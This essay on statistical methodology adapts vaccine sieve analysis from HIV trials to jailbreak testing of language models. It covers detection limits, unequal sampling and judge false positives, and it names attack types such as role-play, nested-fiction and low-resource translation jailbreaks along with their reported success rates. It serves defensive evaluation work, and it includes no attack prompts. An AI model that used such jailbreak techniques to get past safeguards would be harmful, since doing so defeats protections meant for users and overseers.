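A target that receives 100 attempts may be jailbroken by several attack variants, and by some of them many times. An analyst can keep one of these successes, pool them all, or weight them so that a few easy targets don't dominate. Vaccine researchers face the same choice, because one infected person carries many versions of a virus and modern sequencing can read hundreds of them. Their methods also address a problem that jailbreak testers will share, which is that an effective vaccine or defence may leave fewer samples to analyse.

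### What one sequence per person leaves out

An HIV infection usually starts with one or a few founder viruses. These multiply and mutate, and the immune system removes some of their descendants faster than others, so the person ends up with many related but different viruses. Older sequencing methods detected only a small fraction of these variants. Deep sequencing can read hundreds of sequences from one blood sample, but analysts have usually reduced them to a single representative, such as the most common sequence.

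Peng, Juraska and colleagues (2025), in *Vaccine sieve analysis on deep sequencing data using competing risks Cox regression*, show what this can miss. Their invented trial has ten infected people with five sequences each, where 0 means that a sequence matches the vaccine and 1 means that it does not:

| | Sequences in each person | Most common sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Five placebo recipients | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
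| Five vaccine recipients | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The most common sequence is the same in all ten people, so comparing one representative sequence per person shows no difference between the groups. But every vaccine recipient carries a mismatched virus and no placebo recipient does. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables of counts, gives a p-value of 0.008 for this split. Peng and colleagues call such a difference a tail sieve effect because it occurs among each person's rarer viruses. In a jailbreak test, role-play might remain the most successful attack on every goal after safety training, while an unfamiliar attack begins to succeed a few times.

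A single sequence per person also can't show how many virus variants founded the infection. *Sieve analysis of breakthrough HIV-1 sequences in HVTN 505* reports that 5 of 26 infected vaccine recipients in that HIV vaccine trial had several founder variants, compared with 8 of 20 infected placebo recipients. The vaccine may have blocked some founders in people who still became infected, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). HVTN 705 did not support the idea, as Juraska and colleagues found two or more virus lineages in 33% of vaccine cases and 29% of placebo cases.

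### Counting pathogens of each type

Instead of asking which variant infected a person, an analyst can ask how many pathogens of each type did. Follmann and Huang (2018), in *Sieve analysis using the number of infecting pathogens*, use a log-linear model for the expected count of each type. For type f, a simple version is:

log(expected number of type f) = a_f + b_f z

With z defined as before, efficacy against type f is 1 − exp(b_f), the reduction in the average number of infecting pathogens of that type. There is a sieve effect if b_f differs between types. One person can contribute to several types, so the types are no longer competing risks.

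The average count per exposure should include exposures that led to no infection, but nobody observes those in a human trial. Follmann instead calculates this average as the chance of infection per exposure multiplied by the average count among infected people. If both groups meet the pathogen equally often, the hazard ratio compares their chances of infection per exposure, and the data from infected people compare their average counts.

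His example is VAX003, an HIV vaccine trial among 2,546 people in Thailand who injected drugs. There were 105 infections in the vaccine group and 106 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented essentially no infections. But among the 39 participants whose founder viruses were counted, the average was 1.33 with the vaccine and 1.67 with the placebo. Multiplying the vaccine-to-placebo ratio of infections by that of average founder counts gives an efficacy of 21% against founder viruses. The 95% confidence interval runs from −33% to 52%, so this is at most weak evidence of partial protection.

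When infection dates are known, the analyst can weight the copied rows of the Lunn–McNeil test by the counts. A person with three matched founders and one mismatched founder gets a weight of 3 in the matched row and 1 in the mismatched row. Follmann and Huang's version allows for waning protection and for changes in the mix of pathogens during the trial.

Some studies record only the counts at the end of an interval, which is known as passive surveillance. Follmann and Huang give conditions under which the result still measures the effect per exposure. An invented jailbreak test shows why conditions are necessary. A tester attacks equally hard goals in batches of ten attempts:

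| | Undefended | Defended | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches with at least one success | 30% | 20% | 33% |
| Average successes in those batches | 3 | 1.5 | |
| Average successes over all batches | 0.9 | 0.3 | 67% |

If every goal receives ten batches, the total number of successes also gives an efficacy of 67%. If the tester stops work on a goal after the first successful batch, goals receive more batches on average when tested on the defended model. The tester then records an average of 2.92 successes per goal on the undefended model and 1.34 on the defended model, so efficacy appears to be 54%. Dividing total successes by the number of batches restores the correct figure because the goals are equally hard. If some goals were harder than others, the dropout problem from the previous section would remain.

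### One vote per target or one per success

Another option, called multiple outputation, is to draw one pathogen at random from each infected person, run an ordinary sieve analysis, and repeat this thousands of times. The final estimate is the average of the estimates from all the draws. Its variance is the average of the variances from each analysis, minus the variance of the estimates between draws. The subtraction removes the noise from drawing only one pathogen at a time. According to Follmann, researchers analysed the RTS,S malaria trial this way because many children carried several strains of the parasite.

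deCamp (2013), in *Assessing Vaccine Effects in HIV-1 Vaccine Trials*, compared multiple outputation with generalised estimating equations. These equations use all the sequences at once and adjust the standard error because sequences from one person resemble each other. His simulations included the awkward case in which the number of sequences from a person is itself informative.

Follmann describes the choice as between "one person, one vote" and "one pathogen, one vote". In his simulations, keeping a single pathogen per person gave a sieve estimate with 2.1 to 4.2 times the variance of an estimate that used all the counts. Drawing the single pathogen repeatedly recovered much of the lost precision, but the variance was still 1.3 to 1.9 times as high as with all the counts. The methods can also estimate different quantities, so the choice does not depend on precision alone.

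The difference can be very large for jailbreaks. In a hypothetical test of ten goals, the undefended model gives 90 harmful responses on one very easy goal, all to matched attacks. On each of the other nine goals, one matched and one mismatched attack succeed. A defence then blocks all 90 harmful responses on the easy goal and has no effect on the other nine goals.

| | Undefended | Defended | Efficacy |
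|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per success: matched | 99 | 9 | 91% |
| One vote per success: mismatched | 9 | 9 | 0% |
| One vote per goal: matched | 5.5 | 4.5 | 18% |
| One vote per goal: mismatched | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0% |

Counting successes suggests a huge sieve effect, but the effect comes entirely from one goal. A confidence interval from resampling whole goals would show how fragile the result is. Counting goals represents the list better, although it doesn't reflect that the easy goal produced most of the harmful responses. The tester should choose the measure in advance, counting successes if the claim is about the volume of harmful output and goals if it is about the range of requests an attack works on.

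### Estimating the share of mismatched viruses

Multiple outputation and count models take the recorded sequences as correct and complete. Peng and colleagues deal with the case where they are only a sample. Their method estimates efficacy against two types of viral population, those with a substantial share of mismatched viruses and those with almost none:

1. **Count.** For each infected person, the analyst counts K mismatched sequences among the M that the laboratory read. The true share of mismatched viruses in the person's blood, Q, is unknown. If the M sequences are a random sample, K follows a binomial distribution with M draws and probability Q.
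2. **Set a threshold.** The infection belongs to the mismatched type if Q is at least a small value, q₀, and to the matched type otherwise.
3. **Estimate a prior.** The analyst uses all the infected people to estimate how Q varies from person to person. Estimating a prior distribution from the data themselves is called empirical Bayes. In the simulations and in HVTN 705, the vaccine and placebo groups had separate priors. A shared prior would pull uncertain cases in both groups towards the same value and could hide a sieve effect.
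4. **Classify each case.** Bayes' rule combines the prior with the person's own sequences. The updated probability of each value of Q is proportional to Q^K (1 − Q)^(M − K) multiplied by its prior probability. Adding up the probabilities above q₀ gives the chance that the case is of the mismatched type.
5. **Fit a weighted Cox model.** Each case enters the analysis of both types. One with an 86% chance of being mismatched counts as 0.86 of a mismatched infection and 0.14 of a matched one.
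6. **Bootstrap.** The analyst resamples the participants hundreds of times and repeats the prior, the classification and the Cox model each time. The spread of the results gives a standard error that includes the uncertainty about the prior.

An example from Peng and colleagues shows how the number of sequences affects step 4. The prior is a smooth hump centred on a 50% share, and three people have no mismatched sequences in their samples. With a threshold of 5%, chosen here for illustration, the probabilities are:

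| Mismatched sequences | Type by raw share | Chance that the true share is at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | Matched | 99% |
| 0 of 10 | Matched | 86% |
| 0 of 100 | Matched | 3% |

The raw share is zero in all three cases. But one sequence gives very little information about a person's viruses, so the estimate in the first case stays close to the prior, while the estimate in the third depends almost entirely on the person's own data.

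The method therefore needs a reasonable prior. A beta distribution is the simplest choice and gives the beta-binomial model from the previous section, but it cannot represent two separate peaks in the middle of the range. In a simulated example with peaks at 25% and 75%, the best beta distribution smoothed them into one broad shape, while a flexible spline curve followed both. One of the later simulations adds separate probabilities for shares of exactly 0 and 1. Jailbreak data may need this, because Feng and colleagues found too many goals near 0% or 100% success for the beta-binomial model to fit well.

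### Detection limits

No classification method can find variants that are too rare to appear in the sample. If a share Q of the viruses is mismatched, the chance that M sequences include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − Q)^M. Setting this equal to POD, the desired probability of detection, gives the detection limit:

Detection limit = 1 − (1 − POD)^(1/M)

| Samples (M) | Limit for an 80% chance of detection | Limit for a 95% chance |
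|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Peng and colleagues recommend calculating the detection limit from the median number of sequences in each group and using the larger limit as the threshold, q₀, for both groups. With medians of 50 and 100 sequences and an 80% chance of detection, the limits are 3.2% and 1.6%, so q₀ is 3.2%. A researcher who wants to know whether almost all of a person's viruses share a feature can instead use 96.8% (100% − 3.2%).

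The same formula applies to jailbreak attempts. If 100 attempts at one goal with one variant all fail, the tester has reasonable evidence that the variant's success rate on that goal is below about 3%.

### When one group has fewer samples

The number of sequences often depends on how much virus is in the blood, and a vaccine can lower that amount even in people it fails to protect. In HVTN 705, Juraska and colleagues found that samples from vaccine recipients yielded 52 fewer usable sequences on average (95% confidence interval 8 to 96 fewer). The vaccine group also had about half as much virus in the first positive sample, though that difference was not statistically significant.

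Small samples miss rare variants. If 3% of a person's viruses are mismatched, ten sequences will contain none of them 74% of the time. When more of the small samples come from vaccine recipients, more of their mismatched infections are misclassified as matched. The vaccine then seems more effective than it is against mismatched viruses and less effective than it is against matched ones.

Peng and colleagues simulated trials in which efficacy was 25% against both types. About 20% of placebo cases and 40% of vaccine cases had 15 sequences or fewer, and most of the rest had far more. Classifying infections by their raw share produced a false sieve effect in 34% of trials with 1,000 people per group and 78% of trials with 3,000. The rate was higher in larger trials because they estimated the same bias more precisely. The corrected method's false positive rate stayed near the intended 5%. In this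 simulation, which comes from the revised paper, the corrected method's prior had exactly the right shape. In the first version, which used splines that only approximated the true shape, the uncorrected method found false sieve effects in up to 69% of trials, and the corrected method's rate was only slightly too high.

The bias was less severe in another simulation from the revised version, which had the same imbalance and 2,000 people per group. The uncorrected method had a false-positive rate of 12% at a threshold of 1%. Fewer infections in that simulation had shares just above the threshold, which is probably why fewer changed type. Unequal sampling can also hide a real effect. The first version included trials with efficacies of 50% against one type and 5% against the other, and the uncorrected method detected the difference in no more than 5% of them. The corrected method detected it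 in 71% to 96% of trials, depending on their size.

If both groups have the same mixture of large and small samples, misclassification creates no false sieve effect when efficacy is equal, but it still makes real effects harder to find. Discarding people with few sequences would waste data, and could leave an unrepresentative group if those people differ from the rest.

### HVTN 705

The vaccine in HVTN 705 had an overall efficacy of only 14.1%, which left little protection for a sieve analysis to break down by variant. Of the 2,188 participants in the main analysis, 119 became infected, and researchers obtained sequences from 116 of them.

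Juraska and colleagues began with 8,458 yes-or-no features, such as whether a virus had a particular amino acid at one position. They used thresholds of 1% and 99% to test whether a feature was almost absent from a person's viruses or almost universal. With the median of 121 sequences per person, a variant making up 1% of the viruses would appear in the sample 70% of the time. An 80% chance of detection would require a threshold higher than 1%.

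Two screens reduced the number of tests without using the participants' treatment groups. A feature needed at least four infections on each side of the threshold, because with fewer, even a perfect split between the groups might not be significant. It also had to put at least 10% of infections in a different category than their representative sequence did, since otherwise the full set of sequences would add little.

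Only 114 features passed, and none were among the 568 that the researchers had selected on biological grounds. Most of those 568 hardly varied within a person, which suggests that one sequence per person was enough for most of the important questions in this trial. Tail sieve effects are possible in theory, but they may be rare in samples taken soon after infection.

Only one of the 114 features, leucine at position 832, gave a signal. This is the contrast between efficacies of 91.7% and −7.0% mentioned in the first section, and its p-value was 0.0002, or 0.023 after correction for the number of tests. With one representative sequence per person, the efficacies were 46.4% and −8.6%, and the p-value was 0.09. The contrast was similar without the sequences that had a gap at this position, at 87.3% against −22.4%.

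The high estimate is based on very few infections. A rough calculation from the overall infection counts and the two efficacies suggests that the weights for populations with at least 99% leucine add up to about 13 placebo infections and one vaccine infection. The estimate could therefore change considerably if the method divided a few vaccine cases slightly differently.

Juraska and colleagues argue that unequal sequencing can't explain the signal, because the method corrects for it. The correction assumes that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the true share is unrelated to the number of sequences. If slower viral growth leads to both fewer sequences and less varied viruses, some vaccine cases with small samples truly have at least 99% leucine. The correction would then give them too little weight in that category and exaggerate the vaccine's efficacy against it. When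 Peng and colleagues used the raw shares instead, the p-value was 0.027, which would not be significant after adjusting for 114 tests, so the finding depends on the sequencing correction being right.

Juraska and colleagues give reasons for caution besides the position's absence from the vaccine. The analysis was post hoc, the result depends on the 99% threshold, and nearby positions showed no signal. They also suspect that the pattern reflects changes in the virus after infection rather than a selective barrier to infection.

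In HVTN 505, researchers had chosen 54 positions and tested them on the same data. The analyses of single representative sequences in HVTN 705 included a new test of those positions, and efficacy again fell with distance over them (p = 0.015, or 0.11 after correction for multiple tests). Because the positions came from a different trial, the choice did not bias this test. But the vaccines differed, and Juraska and colleagues found no significant trend when they measured distance from two other strains in the HVTN 705 vaccine, so the result only weakly supports the earlier finding.

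### Two ways to apply the method to jailbreaks

Nobody appears to have applied Peng and colleagues' method to jailbreak data. Two versions seem possible, depending on what Q represents:

| | Share of successes | Success rate of one variant |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The share of a target's successes that come from mismatched attacks | The chance that one attempt with a given variant succeeds on the target |
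| M | Recorded successes | Attempts with that variant |
| K | Mismatched successes | Successes with that variant |
| Targets with usable data | Only those with a success | All targets attacked with the variant |
| Records needed | Successful prompts | All attempts |

#### The share of successes

This version is closest to the original, and an analyst can calculate the shares without a record of failed attempts. It also has the same sampling problem, since an effective defence leaves fewer successes on each target.

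In an invented test of 200 goals, attacks eventually succeed on every goal, with or without the defence, and mismatched attacks account for 5% of successes on each goal in both cases. The tester records 50 successes per goal on the undefended model but only five on the defended one, so at least one mismatched success will appear on about 185 goals for the undefended model and 45 for the defended one. An analyst who classifies goals by whether any mismatched attack succeeded would wrongly conclude that the defence works especially well against mismatched attacks, when it reduced both kinds by the same proportion. The same difference in recorded successes could make a narrow defence look broad.

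Peng and colleagues' rule would set the threshold at 27.5%, the detection limit for five successes. That prevents the tester from claiming too much, but it also hides any difference between shares of 5% and 10%.

Thresholds can hide even an extreme sieve effect. Suppose every goal on the undefended model has ten matched successes and one mismatched success, and a defence blocks all the matched attacks and none of the mismatched ones. The mismatched share rises from 9% to 100%. With a threshold of 5%, every goal is classed as mismatched both before and after the defence, so the method estimates zero efficacy against that type and has no goals of the other type for comparison. A count model correctly estimates 100% efficacy against matched attacks and 0% against mismatched ones. Follmann and Huang's approach is therefore the better starting point when the tester has counts from equal numbers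 of attempts.

#### The success rate of one variant

With a full log, it makes more sense to let Q be the success rate of one variant on one goal. If Q is 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of success, so a developer could use 1% as the minimum threshold for counting a goal as vulnerable to a variant.

For each variant and model, the analyst estimates how success rates vary between goals, calculates each goal's probability of being vulnerable, and adds up these probabilities. In a hypothetical example, if the total falls from 120 goals to 40 for variant A and from 120 to 100 for variant B, efficacy is 67% against A and 17% against B. This difference would be a sieve effect. The analysis doesn't need a Cox model because every target has data and the tester has set the number of attempts. The bootstrap should resample whole goals, keeping each goal's results for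 all variants and both models together, so that the comparison between variants is fair.

The correction matters most when the two models receive different numbers of attempts. In another invented case, variant A succeeds on 20% of attempts and variant B on 2%, on every goal and on both models, so the defence does nothing. The tester makes 20 attempts per goal with each variant on the undefended model and 100 on the defended one. The share of goals with at least one success is:

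| | Undefended (20 attempts) | Defended (100 attempts) | Apparent efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 98.8% | 100% | −1% |
| Variant B | 33% | 87% | −161% |

The useless defence seems to make the model far more vulnerable to B and barely change its vulnerability to A. Making the same number of attempts on both models prevents this problem. If that is no longer possible, the classification method can account for the unequal numbers of attempts, because it gives 20 failures less weight as evidence than 100.

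### Where the assumptions fail

The method assumes that samples from a target are random and independent. Peng and colleagues admit that this is only approximately true of sequencing, because the laboratory copies genetic material before reading it and may copy some variants more than others. In HVTN 705, researchers reduced such errors with molecular tags, which help identify copies of the same original molecule.

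Adaptive attack programs violate the assumption much more seriously. A program that succeeds with a role-play prompt may generate dozens of small variations on it. If 40 recorded successes descend from four original prompts and members of each family nearly always succeed together, they provide about as much information as four independent samples. The detection limit at 80% is then 33%, rather than the 3.9% for 40 independent samples. The tester can record which prompt each new prompt came from and count each family once, much as the molecular tags allow researchers to count original molecules. The sample still isn't random, because the program's search still determined which prompts were tried, so a fixed set of prompts is safer for estimating Q.

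The method also assumes that Q is unrelated to M, which is doubtful for jailbreaks when Q is the share of successes. Suppose variant B succeeds on 1% of attempts for every goal, while variant A succeeds on 20% for easy goals and 1% for hard ones. With 100 attempts per variant, an easy goal has about 21 successes, one of them from B (about 5%), and a hard goal has about two, one of them from B (50%). B's share is therefore highest for the goals with the fewest samples, and a prior estimated mainly from easy goals would bias the estimates for hard goals downward. The tester could estimate separate priors for easy and hard goals, using other attempts to sort them, or analyse each variant's success rate instead.

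#### Stopping at the first success

When a tester stops at the first success, each target has at most one success, so the data contain no information about diversity within a target. If Q is the share of successes, M is then 1 for every target with a success, and the detection limit is 80%.

If Q is a success rate, stopping at the first success makes the number of attempts depend on the target's vulnerability, so the defended model receives more attempts. With a limit of 100 attempts, an undefended model with a 5% success rate on every goal receives about 20 attempts per goal, and a defended model with a 1% rate receives about 63. Unequal sampling of this kind caused false sieve effects in the simulations.

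Raw shares badly overestimate the true rates here. A goal reached on the first attempt has a share of 1 in 1, and one reached on the tenth has a share of 1 in 10. The average raw share would be about 16% on the undefended model, where the true rate is 5%, and 4.4% on the defended one, where the true rate is 1%.

The classification step is more robust than its stated assumptions suggest. The probability of a first success at the tenth attempt is Q(1 − Q)⁹, and the probability of exactly one success in ten planned attempts is 10Q(1 − Q)⁹. The factor of 10 is the same for every value of Q, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and doesn't affect the estimate of the prior. The method can therefore still give correct probabilities if the tester uses only one variant, stops according to the recorded results, and includes the targets on which no attempt succeeded. Precision will be poor, because one success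 gives little information about a target's rate.

This protection disappears when a success by another variant can end the test. Suppose a program alternates between variants A and B, and some goals are easy for both. A's successes will end the test early on those goals, so B will have the fewest attempts where it is most likely to succeed. The number of attempts with B then provides information about the goal beyond B's own successes and failures. A defence against A would change this pattern by giving B more attempts on the easy goals. An analyst could try to model both success rates together, but fixing the number of attempts for each variant and target avoids the problem.

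## Judge errors that look like a sieve effect

The calculations so far assume that every recorded success is real. But the judge, usually another language model, can record a success when the response contains nothing harmful. If it does so more often for one variant than for another, a sieve analysis may find a difference in efficacy that does not exist.

### When two success rates are comparable

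Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack, on a certain range of goals, draws a response that actually meets the tester's criteria for harm. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and each measures it accurately.

Their main example of a mismatch is a paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success on 89% of goals for one attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for another. For the first attack, the researchers sampled 392 responses per goal and passed the most promising one to the judge. For the second, they sampled one response per goal. If each response has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the two figures are weak evidence of which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave a smaller Llama 2 model plain requests,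 with no attack, and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, under a different judge.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed a ranking in a similar way. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that uses nested fiction. When they limited both to five candidate responses per goal, which also cut the number of separate searches for the rewriting attack, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the nested-fiction attack 66%. A sieve analysis of two variants involves four success rates, one for each variant on each model, so a mismatch can occur in more places.

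A measurement can also be invalid because some of the goals are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten requests that one benchmark lists as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the rules plainly allow. A well-trained model should answer harmless requests, so these count as successful attacks both before and after training. Suppose a fifth of the goals are harmless and the model always answers them, while training cuts attack success on the rest from 40% to 10%. Measured efficacy will be 46%, although efficacy on the harmful goals is 75%.

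### How false positives distort efficacy

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it records as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly records as successes. The rate that a tester sees depends on both:

Observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In this invented example, safety training lowers the true success rate of variants A and B from 40% to 10%, so efficacy is 75% against both. The judge correctly identifies 90% of real successes for both variants. It mislabels 1% of failures as successes for variant A and 15% for variant B, perhaps because B tends to produce rambling responses that are hard to classify.

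| | Observed, undefended | Observed, defended | Observed efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A (FPR 0.01) | 36.6% | 9.9% | 73% |
| Variant B (FPR 0.15) | 45.0% | 22.5% | 50% |

The judge alone produces the gap between 73% and 50%. More attempts would only make the gap more statistically significant.

Missed successes distort the ratio less than false positives do. A TPR of 0.9 shrinks the real successes on both models by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. False positives add a similar amount to both rates, which inflates the smaller one proportionally more. On the defended model, they account for 13.5 percentage points of variant B's 22.5% recorded success rate, and their share grows as the defence blocks more attacks.

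The judge's TPR cancels out of the efficacy estimate only if it is the same on both models. If the defended model surrounds harmful content with warnings, and the judge therefore catches only 60% of the successful attacks on that model, efficacy against variant A will appear to be 81%.

Even a judge with identical error rates for every variant can create a false sieve effect when the variants differ in strength. Suppose the FPR is 0.15 for both the stronger variant in the table and a weak variant whose true success rate training cuts from 4% to 1%. True efficacy is 75% for both, but observed efficacy is 50% for the stronger variant and 12.5% for the weak one.

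#### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Showing that the judge is equally accurate on both models does not rule out these problems, because accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, combines two kinds of error that push the observed rate in opposite directions. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate. The observed rates are 46% on the first system, which implies a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and 60% on the second, which implies 0.90 and 0.30. If the second system were the undefended model and the first the defended one, a useless intervention would seem to have an efficacy of 23%.

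A judge's accuracy can also be high just because most attacks fail. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on human-labelled responses. On one set of 330 responses, the judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, was 85.5% accurate. Only 73 of those responses were real successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have been 78% accurate. Of the responses the JailbreakBench judge flagged as successes, 35% were failures. The best judge, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, had an FPR of 3.9% on this set and 5.8% on another.

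### Three judges and one set of attacks

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 goals and compared three judges. The first counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third, a Qwen3 language model, checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is.

The attack that translates the request into a language with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3. It had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the lowest under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase.

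A defence tested with that judge would appear useless against translation attacks however well it worked. If the FPR were 95% and the TPR 100%, a cut in true success from 10% to 2.5% would give a measured efficacy of less than 1%.

Changing the judge can create, remove or reverse an apparent sieve effect, because neither judge is stricter on every variant. The nested-fiction attack had no successes in 150 cases under the classifier but 56 under Qwen3, the reverse of the pattern for translation. The true rate for translation attacks may not be 2.7%, since nobody has checked this Qwen3 judge against human labels. The same Qwen3 model wrote the prompts for a persuasion attack, which scored highest of all under the Qwen3 judge.

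### Why the best of many responses is often a false positive

A goal usually counts as achieved if the judge flags any of its responses, so each additional response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If every response is harmless and false positives are independent, the judge flags at least one of K responses with probability 1 − (1 − FPR)^K, where FPR is the false positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an FPR of 1% would produce a false success on 39.5% of goals after 50 responses. In practice, false positives will often cluster on certain goals, which would slow this growth.

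In an invented test, attacks truly succeed on 20% of attempts against the undefended model, and a defence blocks them all. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01, observed efficacy is 95% at one attempt per goal. After 100 attempts per goal, the judge has flagged at least one response on almost every goal for the undefended model and on 63% of goals for the defended one, so observed efficacy falls to 37%. The judge's false positives therefore make a variant tried 100 times per goal look harder to block than one tried once, separately from the growth in ASR@N that comes from real successes.

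Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from a Llama 2 model to each of the 50 plain requests. The success rate was 100% when judged by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. An informal manual check gave about 42%. Some of the flagged responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that of 6,642 responses flagged by one judge, human labellers rated only 1,437 harmful. In one comparison of attacks, the attack that samples many randomly altered prompts ranked first by the judge's count, but last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that were harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. A tester can also calculate efficacy from successes per attempt, which doesn't magnify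 false positives in this way, although the distortion described above remains.

Some attack programs use a judge to guide their search, which makes judge errors more likely because the search may find responses that fool the judge before it finds harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using a different judge for the final verdict. This helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four judges agreed almost unanimously on some goals and were still consistently wrong, so a majority vote can't replace human labels.

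### Correcting the rates with human labels

A tester who knows the TPR and FPR can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

True rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. For variant B on the defended model, it gives (0.225 − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15), or 10%, which is correct. To estimate the TPR and FPR, people have to label a sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts.

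#### Labels from every cell

The sample should cover every cell, meaning every combination of variant and model, because a judge's errors depend on both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that one judge, scoring responses to plain requests, was 45% accurate for one model and 58% accurate for another. The paper's sample was balanced between harmful and harmless responses, all of which another judge had already flagged, so it lacked easy refusals. Accuracy over a whole test would be higher. Mu found that the same judge was 88.3% accurate on a set that included refusals.

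Judging defended models requires particular care. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested no defences, but it mentions one that trains a model to produce meaningless text in response to harmful requests. A judge that looks for refusals could easily count that text as a successful attack.

Correcting a judge's results with error rates from a different sample can produce an impossible estimate, as it does for the MLCommons benchmark. On human-labelled responses, Maple and colleagues found that their judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. In the full benchmark, the judge flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a true violation rate of −42%. The judge must have had a much lower false positive rate in the full benchmark, perhaps because it contained more plain refusals.

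Using one set of labels for both models can also reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with known answers. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correction with labels from only one model widened the estimated deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge could hardly tell the more accurate model's right answers from its wrong ones. Its TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.09 on that model, compared with 0.38 on the other.

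The same could happen in a jailbreak test. If variant B's FPR were 0.15 on the undefended model but 0.05 on the defended one, because safety training had made refusals clearer, the observed rate on the defended model would be 13.5%. Correcting it with the undefended model's FPR would put the true rate at −2% and the efficacy above 100%.

#### What the correction costs in precision

A corrected rate is less certain than a raw one, because the TPR and FPR are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an interval that includes this uncertainty. In their example, about 200 labels make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. But the corrected rate there is exactly zero, and they cut the interval off at zero, so most tests would need more labels.

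*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the formula with prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI takes the judge's success rate on all responses and subtracts the judge's average error on a random labelled sample. Suppose the judge flags 22.5% of all responses. In a labelled sample of 200, it flags 45 (22.5%), while humans find 20 successes (10%). The judge's average error is then 12.5 percentage points, and the PPI estimate is 22.5 − 12.5, or 10%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human success rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the unlabelled and labelled responses. The fraction is small when the judge is poor.

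The following table applies their formulas to variant B, with 1,000 judged responses and another 200 human-labelled ones from each model. It treats all responses as independent.

| Method | True rate on the defended model | Efficacy (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, no correction | 22.5% ± 2.6 points | 50% (43% to 56%) |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 10% ± 7.4 points | 75% (47% to 88%) |
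| PPI | 10% ± 5.6 points | 75% (55% to 86%) |
| PPI++ | 10% ± 3.6 points | 75% (63% to 83%) |
| Human labels only | 10% ± 4.2 points | 75% (61% to 84%) |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and excludes the true efficacy of 75%. The human labels alone do better than either the Rogan–Gladen formula or basic PPI, so a judge with this many false positives adds little when real successes are rare. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences, and none was good enough for the Rogan–Gladen formula to beat human labels alone.

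To compare two variants, an analyst has to combine the uncertainty in both efficacies. If the second variant's efficacy were as uncertain as the first's, the ratio of their remaining risks would have to reach about 2.9 for the sieve effect to be significant with the Rogan–Gladen formula, and about 1.7 with PPI++. At this rate, testing ten variants on two models would need 4,000 labels.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains valid when real successes are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, provided the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. PPI does not, so it needs a random sample from the test itself. The formula fails as the TPR approaches the FPR, because it divides by their difference, which is then close to zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood as an alternative for imperfect judges. Fiedler advises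 making a weaker claim in such cases rather than looking for the estimator with the most favourable result.

#### A cheaper check for efficacy

A tester who cares only about efficacy can label just the responses that the judge flagged. For variant B, humans would confirm 80% of the flagged responses on the undefended model and 40% on the defended one. Multiplying the observed rates by these shares gives 36% and 9%, so efficacy is 75%. Both rates are slightly too low because they leave out the successes that the judge missed, but this doesn't affect efficacy if the judge misses the same proportion on both models. The tester must measure the share separately for each model, because applying the undefended model's 80% to both would leave the efficacy estimate at 50%.

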